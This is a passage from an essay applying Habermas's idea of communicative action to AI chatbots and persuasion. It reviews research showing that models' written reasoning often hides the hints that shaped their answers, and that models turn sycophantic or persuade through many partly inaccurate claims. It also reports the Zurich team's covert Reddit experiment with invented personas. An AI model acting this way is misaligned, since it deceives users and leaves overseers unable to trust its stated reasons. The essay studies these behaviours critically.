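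Some honest speakers would score badly. The shopkeeper who wants the shelter because people sleep in his doorway would be marked down under the third heading for appealing to his own business interests. A consultant who had read the coding instructions could write a speech that scored well under every heading he controlled by giving two linked reasons, speaking respectfully of the people sleeping in doorways and acknowledging the other side's arguments. The index is useful for comparing debates because it picks up changes in how people treat one another's arguments, but a high score is weak evidence that any single speaker is honest.

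### Comments that changed someone's mind

On the coordination reading, the kind of speech depends on what brought the hearer to agree, which a transcript of the speaker's words can't show. The Reddit forum ChangeMyView provides some of the missing evidence. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, even slightly, they mark it with a "delta" and explain what changed.

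Corrado Monti, Luca Maria Aiello and colleagues (2022), in *The Language of Opinion Change on Social Media Under the Lens of Communicative Action*, studied more than 46,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from the forum. They used language-processing software to detect social signals in each comment, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust or stressing what two people have in common. Comments with none of these signals were about 77 per cent less likely to change the recipient's mind than comments with at least one. Knowledge, similarity and trust were the signals most often associated with a change of mind.

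Monti and colleagues saw this as support for Habermas, who held that hearers respond to what a speaker is doing in saying something. Their other findings fit his view less well. Appeals to power and expressions of emotional support were also associated with changed minds. Conflict could help too, particularly when a commenter was replying to someone already combative.

The study was correlational, so people who express trust may also argue well. The forum also attracts users who, unlike the resident at the door, have said they are willing to reconsider. Still, it provides a human baseline for written persuasion, and researchers have since compared AI-written arguments with those of its users.

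The signals can't help an observer tell the canvassers apart, because an employer who read the study would tell his canvasser to share a fact, mention that he grew up nearby and say how much he trusts the resident's judgement. The explanations that go with the deltas are more promising, because in them the hearer says what changed her mind. If she says it was a fact she could check, that is some evidence that reasons brought about the agreement. But she may be wrong about the cause, and she can't mention anything the speaker hid from her.

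### Machines as coders

Human coders are slow, and a single online debate can run to tens of thousands of comments. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Puschmann and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether large language models (LLMs) could do the scoring. They compared several models with publicly available parameters, chose the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and computing requirements, and used it to score 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on the social network X.

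They scored two sets of qualities. "Type I" covers those Habermas's readers usually look for, such as rationality and civility. "Type II" adds emotion and storytelling, so that people don't lose points for arguing less formally. The woman who set out nineteen pairs of shoes at the town meeting would get some credit on Type II.

Type II qualities are harder to detect because they often depend on hints and context, and some are rare. Rarity makes accuracy misleading, as in the example of the two coders. If only 5 comments in 100 tell a story, a program that never finds a story is right 95 per cent of the time. Frey and colleagues concluded that LLMs can capture these qualities reliably despite both problems. Their conclusion is about how well a model reproduces the labels that the researchers treat as correct, so it can't be more trustworthy than those labels. A model that performs well on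 German comments about climate may do worse on another subject or in another language.

Public speakers were more civil and rational than other users, and more inclined to appeal to the common good. The other users showed more negative emotion, but they were also funnier and responded to one another more. A politician's staff can write a courteous post about the common good and never read the replies. Habermas's standard depends on whether people answer challenges, so the ruder group may have come closer to meeting it.

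Frey and colleagues proposed the method for finding debates that need intervention and tracking the quality of discussion over time. It seems well suited to these uses, since errors about individual comments matter less in a comparison of thousands.

In *A Phenomenological Experiment of Human-AI Communication to Study Online Discourse*, a researcher asked a chatbot to identify the validity claims in messages from an online discussion and the speech acts that went with them. After seeing an example, the chatbot worded both correctly in the researcher's judgement, and its wording became more accurate after further instructions. The researcher rated its performance as high but dependent on the quality of the instructions.

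This is the account of one researcher, who supplied the example and the corrections and also judged the chatbot's answers. The chatbot may have improved because it learned the task, or only because it moved closer to the answers the researcher had in mind. A firmer test would have several people code the same messages without seeing each other's work or the chatbot's, and then compare the results.

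Even a chatbot that passed this test would only have identified which claims a speaker raises, and the two canvassers raise the same ones.

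## Can an AI system make claims and answer for them?

A chatbot that labels the claims in other people's messages also writes messages that appear to make claims. Suppose the night-shelter campaign puts a chatbot on its website, and the resident uses it before she votes. It writes, "On the coldest night of last winter, nineteen people slept outdoors in this town." When she asks who counted them, it gives the source. When she asks about the hostel across the river, it compares the costs. Because it never tires or takes offence, it seems at first to do better than the open canvasser.

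Habermas holds that a speaker who makes a claim vouches for its truth, its rightness and her own sincerity. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can do this or only produces the kind of sentences that speakers usually vouch for.

### Performance without agency

The philosopher Paolo Monti (not the Monti of the ChangeMyView study) argued from Habermas's own standpoint in *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024) that an AI system only produces sentences, without making claims or answering for them. He relied on Habermas's idea of communicative competence, which drew on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of linguistic competence. Communicative competence is knowing how to make claims that others can challenge and how to respond when they do. Monti thinks LLMs have this competence only in a form derived from the people whose writing they learned from.

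He argues that each validity claim depends on a relation the speaker has. A claim to truth depends on her access to the natural world, a claim to rightness on her relations with other members of society, and a claim to sincerity on her inner life. People have these relations because they share a lifeworld, the background of experience and practice that speakers draw on. An LLM has only processed texts by people who had a lifeworld.

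In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) revised the argument using Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it. He called chatbots "linguistic machines", a new kind of speaker in which performance is separated from agency. In both papers, he holds that communicative agents can change their conduct in response to reasons. A chatbot adapts to what its users write, but its developers set its rules and often keep them secret. If they ban a word, he says, the chatbot can't use the word, contest the ban or revise it.

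Some of these premises describe what current systems can do and may not hold for new ones, while others concern what it means to make a claim.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot can't check what it writes against the world | Empirical | A system that looks things up and corrects itself |
| It can't contest or revise its developers' rules | Mostly empirical | A system that argues against a rule and can get it changed |
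| It has no inner states for its words to express | Empirical, with no agreed test | Internal states that work like beliefs or feelings |
| Only a member of a shared lifeworld can claim rightness | Conceptual | An argument that reasons about norms hold whoever offers them |
| Only someone who reflects on her own conduct acts communicatively | Conceptual | An argument that responding well to reasons is enough |

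### Facts and commitments

The premise about checking is out of date. In 2024, Monti wrote that LLMs had no direct access to the natural world and so could not verify their own claims. Many chatbots now search the web, read documents and run calculations while they answer. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, add that most leading systems also process sound and video, and that some can act on their surroundings through a body. Monti still maintained in 2026 that these systems have no experience of the world. They have never slept outdoors in winter, but the open canvasser took her number of people sleeping outdoors from a report that the chatbot can also fetch.

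Vouching for a number involves more than retrieving it. Williams and Bayne say people expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain why she thinks it true, avoid contradicting it a moment later and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. They think advanced chatbots do all this to an impressive degree. They also cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two of Meta's LLaMA language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. So something at least a little like belief affects what these models write, though other researchers urge caution about such results.

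Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose in *AI assertion* that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. Neither condition mentions a lifeworld. A model trained only to predict the next word fails the first condition, but one further trained for correctness may meet it.

Sanctions are the harder requirement. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of a chatbot's errors, and developers use people's ratings to adjust it, but Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which distrust is bad for the chatbot. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press its complaints button. Users keep track of the thermometer's accuracy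 and it responds to them, yet nobody would say that it asserts the temperature. To have something to lose, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something, and Butlin and Viebahn find little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

Williams and Bayne draw a milder conclusion from similar evidence. Suppose someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says, "Zoo!" She may only half understand the word, and she doesn't care about her reputation for accuracy, but she is on the way to making assertions. They call toddlers and chatbots "proto-asserters" because each has some features of an asserter, or has them to a limited degree. The thermometer doesn't qualify, since it can't defend its readings or switch from stating to joking. This seems a better description of current chatbots than a plain yes or no. It doesn't help the resident much, though,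 because people don't hold toddlers responsible for the accuracy of what they say.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots can't assert at all. A cooperative speaker respects her hearer by taking account of what the hearer wants from the conversation and acting accordingly. Accepting such respect without returning it is "mooching", so if chatbots respected us, we would owe them respect in return. Almotahari thinks we owe them none and concludes that they don't respect us. The argument is unlikely to persuade anyone undecided, because a person who isn't sure whether chatbots respect us will be equally unsure what we owe them.

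He also suggests that a chatbot may resemble a reliable clock. We learn the time from a clock without its giving us its word. The hired canvasser, by contrast, could give the resident his word, and he abuses her trust in it. If the comparison is right, a misleading chatbot does not itself betray her trust, and she has to look for whoever set it up.

### Speaking for a town it doesn't live in

If the resident asks the chatbot why the town owes strangers a bed, it can give reasons, consider the burden on the neighbours and even raise the problem of the man with the dog. Monti doesn't deny this, but he says that a claim to rightness depends on relations between peers who live together, and a chatbot isn't such a peer.

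Habermas's principle (U) gives him some support, since it tests a norm by its consequences for the interests of everyone concerned. The chatbot pays no rates and will never need the shelter or hear noise from it at night. As far as anyone knows, it has no interests at stake, so its agreement adds nothing to the norm's validity. The "we" is therefore misleading if it writes "We should look after our neighbours".

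But the rules of argument protect objections regardless of who makes them, as Albrecht Wellmer pointed out. A council that ignored the point about dogs because a chatbot raised it would still be ignoring something relevant. So a chatbot can contribute reasons about what is right, even though its acceptance can't help make anything right. Its description of what the man in the doorway wants is a guess from other people's writing until someone asks him.

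Monti reaches a similar position from Habermas's remarks on animals. Habermas thought that people who deal with animals take on a responsibility the animals can't return. Monti infers that something can take part in our dealings without being our equal, and that the people involved then bear the responsibility.

His example of the banned word combines several abilities. Whether a chatbot can use the word depends on how the developers enforce the ban. If a separate filter deletes the word, the chatbot can't get it to the user, but if the ban is only an instruction, users sometimes talk chatbots out of following it. A current chatbot can also write a reasonable case against the ban if asked, but it can't revise the ban or make a lasting concession. If the resident shows the chatbot that an argument is bad, it may agree with her, but an ordinary conversation doesn't change the underlying model,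 so the next visitor may get the same argument, just as the hired canvasser repeated a refuted sentence next door.

Many employees can't change their employers' rules either. A call-centre worker reads from a script, but she can tell the caller that she disagrees with it, or resign. On Monti's view, she differs from the chatbot because she understands the reasons and can direct her own life by them. More transcripts alone couldn't establish this difference, since the question is whether writing an argument against a rule amounts to objecting to it.

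### Stated reasons and operative reasons

Habermas thought speakers can't prove their sincerity with reasons and can only make it credible by how they behave afterwards. In 2024, Monti objected that LLMs can't act except by writing. Chatbots can now place orders and edit files, so people can compare what a chatbot writes with what it does. Monti's later paper relies instead on the claim that LLMs have no subjective states, so whatever they write about their feelings comes from a design that imitates people. If he is right, a chatbot that writes "I worry about those nineteen people" misleads the reader, and its designers are at fault.

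Researchers can test whether the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer, without deciding whether the model has feelings. The hired canvasser would fail this test.

Many LLMs write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common test of faithfulness. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then repeat the question with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", choosing C at random from the answers the model didn't give. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

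A model's stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models and, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), found that their reasoning mentioned the hints they had used in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds that reasoning models are still more faithful than other LLMs. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful hints less than 2 per cent of the time. We would not consider a human canvasser candid if he disclosed influences this selectively.

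Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that leading models sometimes showed a systematic bias when answering naturally worded questions, then wrote a justification that didn't mention the bias.

However, leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false. Someone who hears that a professor supports the shelter may look at the question again and find a good argument she had missed. If she then gives only the argument, she hasn't misreported her reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues similarly that an LLM's reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also warns that reasoning may mention a hint that had no influence. Its experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which is small by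 current standards.

Other researchers cut the written reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably did little to produce it. The results vary with the model and the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites one experiment in which the written steps stopped influencing the answer 70 to 85 per cent of the way through.

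*Position* (2026), which argues for training LLMs to be self-consistent, describes a test closer to Habermas's idea of consistent behaviour. Researchers change the factor the model called decisive and check whether its answer changes as its stated reasons imply. Suppose a chatbot says it recommends the shelter because it costs less per bed than the hostel. If it still recommends the shelter after someone swaps the two costs, cost wasn't its reason. The resident can try this herself with a chatbot, which she can't do with a man on her doorstep.

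How faithful a model is depends partly on its developers. Young (2026) tested twelve models with publicly available parameters and found faithfulness scores from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Training method predicted the score better than model size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered its faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without making it less accurate. The hired canvasser's employer did much the same when he kept whichever sentence won the most votes without caring why the canvasser believed it.

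These studies measure faithfulness in different ways, so their percentages aren't comparable, and the newest commercial models may do better or worse. Even so, the resident can't yet treat the reasons in a chatbot's answer as a reliable account of where the answer came from, though she can still judge whether they are good reasons.

### The company behind the chatbot

If chatbots can't answer for what they write, perhaps the people who build or use them should, as Philip Nickel proposed in 2013. He imagined a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words in the shop, but the father is responsible for the request. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel applied the idea to a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department has endorsed the system's messages in advance, so each fine is the department's act.

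Williams and Bayne reply that no one obviously answers for what a general-purpose chatbot says, since its developers never see most of its sentences and haven't endorsed them. They also raise a difficulty taken from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script isn't asserting anything herself, but a spokeswoman who chooses her own words asserts something about what her employer thinks. A chatbot does more than read from a script. But if it is like a spokeswoman, it must be able to make assertions of its own, and the proxy view was proposed because chatbots seemed to lack the abilities this requires.

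In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines a household assistant that learns its owner's habits. If it orders chocolate and socks arrive, the shop owes the owner an apology. But if the owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food, the company replies that the product works as advertised and still has to learn. Nobody at the company chose the assistant's words or could have predicted them, so it seems pointless to resent anyone there. Assertions and promises create obligations to particular people, but here nobody seems to have those obligations. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our idea of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or admit that we have no words for what they do.

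His argument shows that blame may be out of place, but a speaker can be answerable for a statement without being to blame for it. A newspaper editor prints a correction to an article he never read because he runs the paper. A company that offers the public a chatbot is likewise answerable for its statements, and a campaign that gives one a briefing and a purpose is even more so. Löhr is right that neither the company nor the campaign can answer on the spot. The passenger who put out his cigarette relied on a flight attendant who could respond at once, and a complaints form is a poor substitute for that.

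Monti divides the responsibility between owners, developers, users and people who pass the text on. They have to disclose that an AI system wrote it and who brought it into the discussion, and respond when someone disputes it. He thinks disclosure matters most in formal politics, where citizens are supposed to make their own laws. People can also act as a chatbot's "moral proxies" by adopting one of its claims and taking responsibility for it. But when so many people share responsibility, the owner may refer a resident who disputes a claim to the developer, who refers her to the campaign.

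### Challenge without a speaker

It may not matter who or what is speaking, as long as the hearer can challenge what she hears. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) comes close to this view, proposing that AI outputs should rest on warrants people can challenge, not on the system's confidence alone, so that people can still judge for themselves when automated speech enters public debate.

The coordination reading of Habermas supports the same conclusion, since its test is whether reasons brought the hearer to agree. If the resident checks the count, tries reversing the costs and decides that the shelter is worth having, she has reached her view through reasons, regardless of what kind of thing a chatbot is.

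But she can only challenge what she can see. She doesn't know what instructions the campaign gave the chatbot, and its own account of them may be false. Its choice of words is even harder to question. Monti raises this worry in his 2026 paper, drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that people work out what they value in a language they share with others. Suppose the most popular chatbot calls every night shelter a "magnet". Each resident can object to the word, but few will notice it, and soon they may be using it themselves. Monti calls this linguistic value capture. He sees a risk of domination because companies and governments could shape the words in which citizens think without having to answer to them. He presents this as a possible development, and also cites research suggesting that the values LLMs express are erratic and change with the context, which would make it harder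 to push steadily in one direction.

The resident's agreement with a chatbot is also one-sided. Habermas thought that people who argue a moral question through can know that they have become convinced together. Monti points out that the chatbot can write that it is convinced, but it can't share her conviction. She may leave the conversation with better reasons, but she still has to put them to her neighbours before the town can agree on anything.

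### The third canvasser

The chatbot on the campaign's website uses the same sentence as the town's two canvassers. It has no fee to hide and doesn't want the shelter, but the people who put it there do want it. The hired canvasser's employer had the excuse that another man made the claims at the resident's door. If he replaces that man with a chatbot, he loses the excuse, because no other person is making the claims.

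The campaign must therefore redeem the chatbot's claims. If the count is wrong, the chatbot can apologise to the resident, but only the campaign or the developer can stop it from giving other people the wrong number. If she disputes that the town owes anyone a bed, members of the campaign should be ready to argue the point with her in person, as people who will live with the result. On sincerity, they can tell her what they instructed the chatbot to do and whether they chose its arguments by testing them on people like her. The developer has to answer for what only it knows, including how it trained the model. A notice that the chatbot may make mistakes is fair warning, but the campaign can't use its answers to ask for her vote and then decline to stand behind them.

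If the resident instead asks a general chatbot about the shelter, no campaign is responsible for the reply. The chatbot's developer should answer for its accuracy and hidden instructions, but has never agreed to defend an opinion about shelter beds in her town. She can weigh the chatbot's reasons as she would those in an unsigned leaflet. If she repeats them to a neighbour, she makes the claim herself, and he can ask her to defend it.

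## How do AI systems that persuade measure up in experiments?

Researchers have had AI systems try to change the minds of tens of thousands of people. We can compare what these systems do with what the standard requires, whether or not a chatbot can really make a claim. The resident needs to know three things about anyone trying to persuade her: what the speaker wants, whether somebody could support the speaker's claims if she challenged them, and whether a good objection would change what the speaker says. Most of the researchers wanted to measure how far opinions moved, so their results are more useful for some of these questions than others.

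### Invented identities on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where users award a delta to anyone who changes their view. Neither the users nor the moderators knew. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that the team replied to 1,061 posts. Some replies came from LLMs that saw only the post. Others came from LLMs that also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. A third set came from a model that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas.

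For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and an LLM chose one in a knockout tournament. The hired canvasser's employer used sample voters for much the same purpose. An account then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to make sure it wasn't harmful.

Posters later deleted more than half of the posts, which left 478 in the results. Posters gave a delta to 18 per cent of the AI replies that used guesses about their characteristics, 17 per cent of those based on the post alone, and 9 per cent of those from the specially trained model, compared with about 3 per cent of human replies. The Decoder counts differently and reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent.

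The human figure includes hasty replies, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. But hasty replies don't explain the whole gap, since the AI replies based on the post alone also did better than about 96 per cent of the forum's most successful persuaders. Guessing the posters' characteristics intruded on their privacy and made no detectable difference to how persuasive the replies were.

The moderators reported that some accounts had also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team's write-up describes the drafting process in detail but doesn't mention these identities.

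The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". In his later scheme, Habermas condemns this kind of aim, which a speaker can achieve only by hiding it. The researchers pointed out that people come to the forum to hear arguments against their views. This makes the forum a better place for the experiment than a doorstep, but the users had invited replies under rules that banned AI-written comments.

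The deltas don't all count equally against the experiment. Suppose one reply argued that paying physics teachers more than English teachers would divide a school's staff. That argument is equally good whoever wrote it, so a poster who later learned about the experiment would have no reason to take back the delta. But if a reply relied on its supposed author's experiences, a poster who learned that the author didn't exist would lose the reason for awarding the delta. On the coordination reading, reasons persuaded the first poster and deception persuaded the second, but the team counted both deltas as successes.

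The moderators complained to the university. They said its ethics commission had formally warned the principal investigator but refused to oppose publication, because the project yielded "important insights" at minimal risk. The university then told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered legal action.

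Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Her question supports the narrower version of Habermas's parasitism argument, that a fake arguer benefits from the trust honest arguers have earned. The accounts succeeded partly because the forum's users had spent years arguing in good faith, and those users are left with the resulting suspicion.

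Other researchers have recruited paid volunteers, who at least know they are taking part in a study. In the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), participants signed a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI model, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards. In the later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

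The 2026 paper also cites evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. If that holds on Reddit, the Zurich accounts could have disclosed that they were AI without becoming much less persuasive. But the forum would have removed them, so the secrecy served mainly to get round one of the community's own rules.

### Facts that might not survive a challenge

In a 2025 paper later published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI systems were and how often their claims were true. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further toward the position than people who had no such conversation.

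The researchers used one LLM to pick out 466,769 checkable claims and another, with access to web search, to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores matched the LLM's closely (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 per cent did. That threshold is lenient, and accuracy varied widely.

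The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the LLM was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But when the most persuasive models followed the facts-and-evidence instruction, a smaller share of their claims was rated accurate, as this table shows.

| Model | Told to concentrate on facts | Given other instructions |
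|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

When GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts, more than a third of its claims were inaccurate, so its implied guarantee that they were true was unreliable.

Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two openly available Llama models, this increased the effect on opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 raised persuasiveness by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy by 12.5.

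The models apparently persuaded people by making many claims, not by making false ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it persuaded no more people. The number of false claims also made no difference once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. But when the models made more claims, a larger share of them were false. In the most persuasive combinations, a model made about 22 claims in a conversation, of which 30 per cent (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average was about 6 claims, of which 16 per cent (about one) were inaccurate.

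A model can therefore fail the standard without any plan to deceive. A selection process that scores only changes of opinion even fits the working definition of propaganda, because it ignores whether the claims would survive challenge. It also lacks a limit that the employer observed when he kept his best-scoring sentence, since he chose only among true ones.

### AI against people paid to persuade

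The 2026 experiments compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the 87 people who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Hackenburg and colleagues measured each group's effect against a neutral chat with an AI system, again on a scale of 0 to 100.

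| Human persuaders | Number | Change of opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The people in this table resemble the hired canvasser more than the open one. The professionals earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and received a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. The experiments therefore show that AI systems persuaded better than people when both had a fixed goal, but not how either compares with someone who would drop her case if she met a good objection.

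The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

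A typical conversation had 37 claims in six or seven exchanges, or nearly six in each reply, and a participant can't challenge them all. Making more good points in the time available is a fair advantage by any standard, but participants had little chance to check whether the points were good. If a participant left to look one up, the chat closed after four minutes without activity. Participants also couldn't tell good information from bad. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others much less, so AI persuasion doesn't have to be inaccurate.

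Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people better. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular hearer, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The experiments don't show which is right, but the answer matters on the coordination reading of Habermas's distinction. In the first two cases, reasons persuade the hearer, provided the claims are true. In the third, the length of the list persuades her, and a list of irrelevant claims might work as well.

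A follow-up survey in September 2026 gives a little evidence against the third explanation. People tend to abandon opinions more quickly if they adopted them without much thought. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. People persuaded by AI therefore kept at least as large a share of their change in opinion as those persuaded by humans, which suggests that they had thought about it at least as carefully. But both groups had lost nearly all of the change, so the result does little to recommend either kind of persuader.

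The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, they gave about 21p more after talking with the AI and about 7p more after talking with the canvasser. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. If what it wrote was true, donors had a reason to give that they could keep after learning how the experiment worked. The charity's good purpose wouldn't excuse false claims, going by the housing director's example.

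### Refusing to move and giving way

In all these experiments, objections could change the AI's next argument but not its conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the AI's positions in advance, and ChangeMyView requires every direct reply to challenge the post. In the respect that matters to the resident, the systems behaved like the hired canvasser, who will answer any question but can't change position.

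A speaker with a fixed conclusion can be open about it, like the barrister in the shelter case. A campaign could say that its chatbot is an advocate and will not change sides. But nobody argued the other side in the experiments, as someone would in court, so participants had to work out for themselves what it would have answered. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

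A chatbot with no position to defend may fail in the opposite way, by agreeing with whoever is talking to it, which researchers call sycophancy. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) describes 2024 work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on people's preferences among AI answers. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. Both people and "preference models", programs that predict which answers people will like, sometimes favoured a sycophantic answer over a correct one. Developers use such preferences in training, so they may be rewarding sycophancy. In the tests with planted hints, models similarly changed their answers to match a professor's supposed preference, even though it came with no argument.

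A chatbot that gives in without being given a reason fails Habermas's standard, even though it may seem to show the openness the standard requires. Suppose the resident tells a general chatbot that nobody slept outdoors last winter, and it replies with the count of people who did. She writes "That's wrong" twice, and it apologises and agrees with her. She has given it no reason, so in Habermas's terms a claim to power has worked where only a claim to validity should. She may also leave thinking that she won the argument, whereas the fanatic who can't be moved at least lets her know that she hasn't persuaded him.

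To find out whether a system responds to reasons, we therefore have to vary the reasons and the pressure separately. Researchers could give a chatbot a strong objection in one set of conversations, such as accounts showing that the hostel could take the same people for half the money. In another set, users would only insist or claim to be experts. If the chatbot changed its position in 60 of 100 conversations of the first kind and 55 of 100 of the second, it would seem open to argument, but the objection would have made a difference in only about 5 conversations in 100. The researchers would also have to start some conversations from the opposite position, in case the chatbot leaned towards one side.

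*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) comes closer to testing for communicative action than the experiments on persuasion do, because it treats influence as running both ways. The researchers had 266 people each debate a controversial topic with an LLM and examined how the opinions of both changed turn by turn. They also tested whether it mattered if the LLM knew something about the person. Judging whether a model responds to reasons requires measuring how far its opinion moves, but that measurement can't distinguish a model that moves towards its user because of a good argument from one that is only trying to please.

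### Trust in the wording

Dönmez and Falenska also ran their own experiment, which they present as a study of communicative action. They took 13,504 ChangeMyView posts on social and political subjects, all written before 2016, and asked three LLMs to reply to each, telling them they had one chance to change the poster's view. They compared the replies with 7,254 human comments that had won deltas, using the method that Corrado Monti's study of the forum used to detect social signals.

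Nearly every AI reply expressed trust, often by starting with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second rarest signal in the successful human comments. The AI replies were also far more likely to express support, but they were less likely to share knowledge or stress similarity, the two signals that most distinguished successful human comments from unsuccessful ones.

The researchers then showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a successful human comment and a reply from GPT-3.5-turbo, and asked which was likelier to change the poster's mind. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the AI reply in 83 per cent of cases. The judges were guessing what would persuade the poster, whereas the human comment had actually done so. The result is also weak evidence about current systems. GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B were already old when the researchers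 ran them in December 2024, and the newer models in the 2026 persuasion experiments used far more facts in their replies.

The larger difficulty is that Dönmez and Falenska define trust as the will to rely on another person's actions or judgement, but the software can detect only the words that people use when they have this will. Someone who hasn't thought about the poster's perspective can still write "I understand your perspective". Only the writer's later actions could make such words credible, and there were none here, because each model wrote a single reply and the poster, who had written years earlier, couldn't answer it.

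Readers also learn nothing about a particular post from a sign that appears in nearly every reply. When the open canvasser said she understood a resident's perspective, the resident could take it as a response to something the resident had said, but would be right to ignore it if the canvasser said it at every door before anyone had spoken. The study is therefore better evidence that LLMs imitate communicative action than that they engage in it, and it shows that the imitation appeals to people who read the replies.

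GPT-3.5-turbo also mirrored the signal in a post more often than successful human commenters did, for instance by answering an expression of support with more support. Dönmez and Falenska call the models' close matching of a poster's intent sycophantic and note that matching is also associated with persuasion among people. But a reply can match a post's tone and ignore its argument, so the matching isn't evidence that the models respond to reasons.

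### A change of style before an audience

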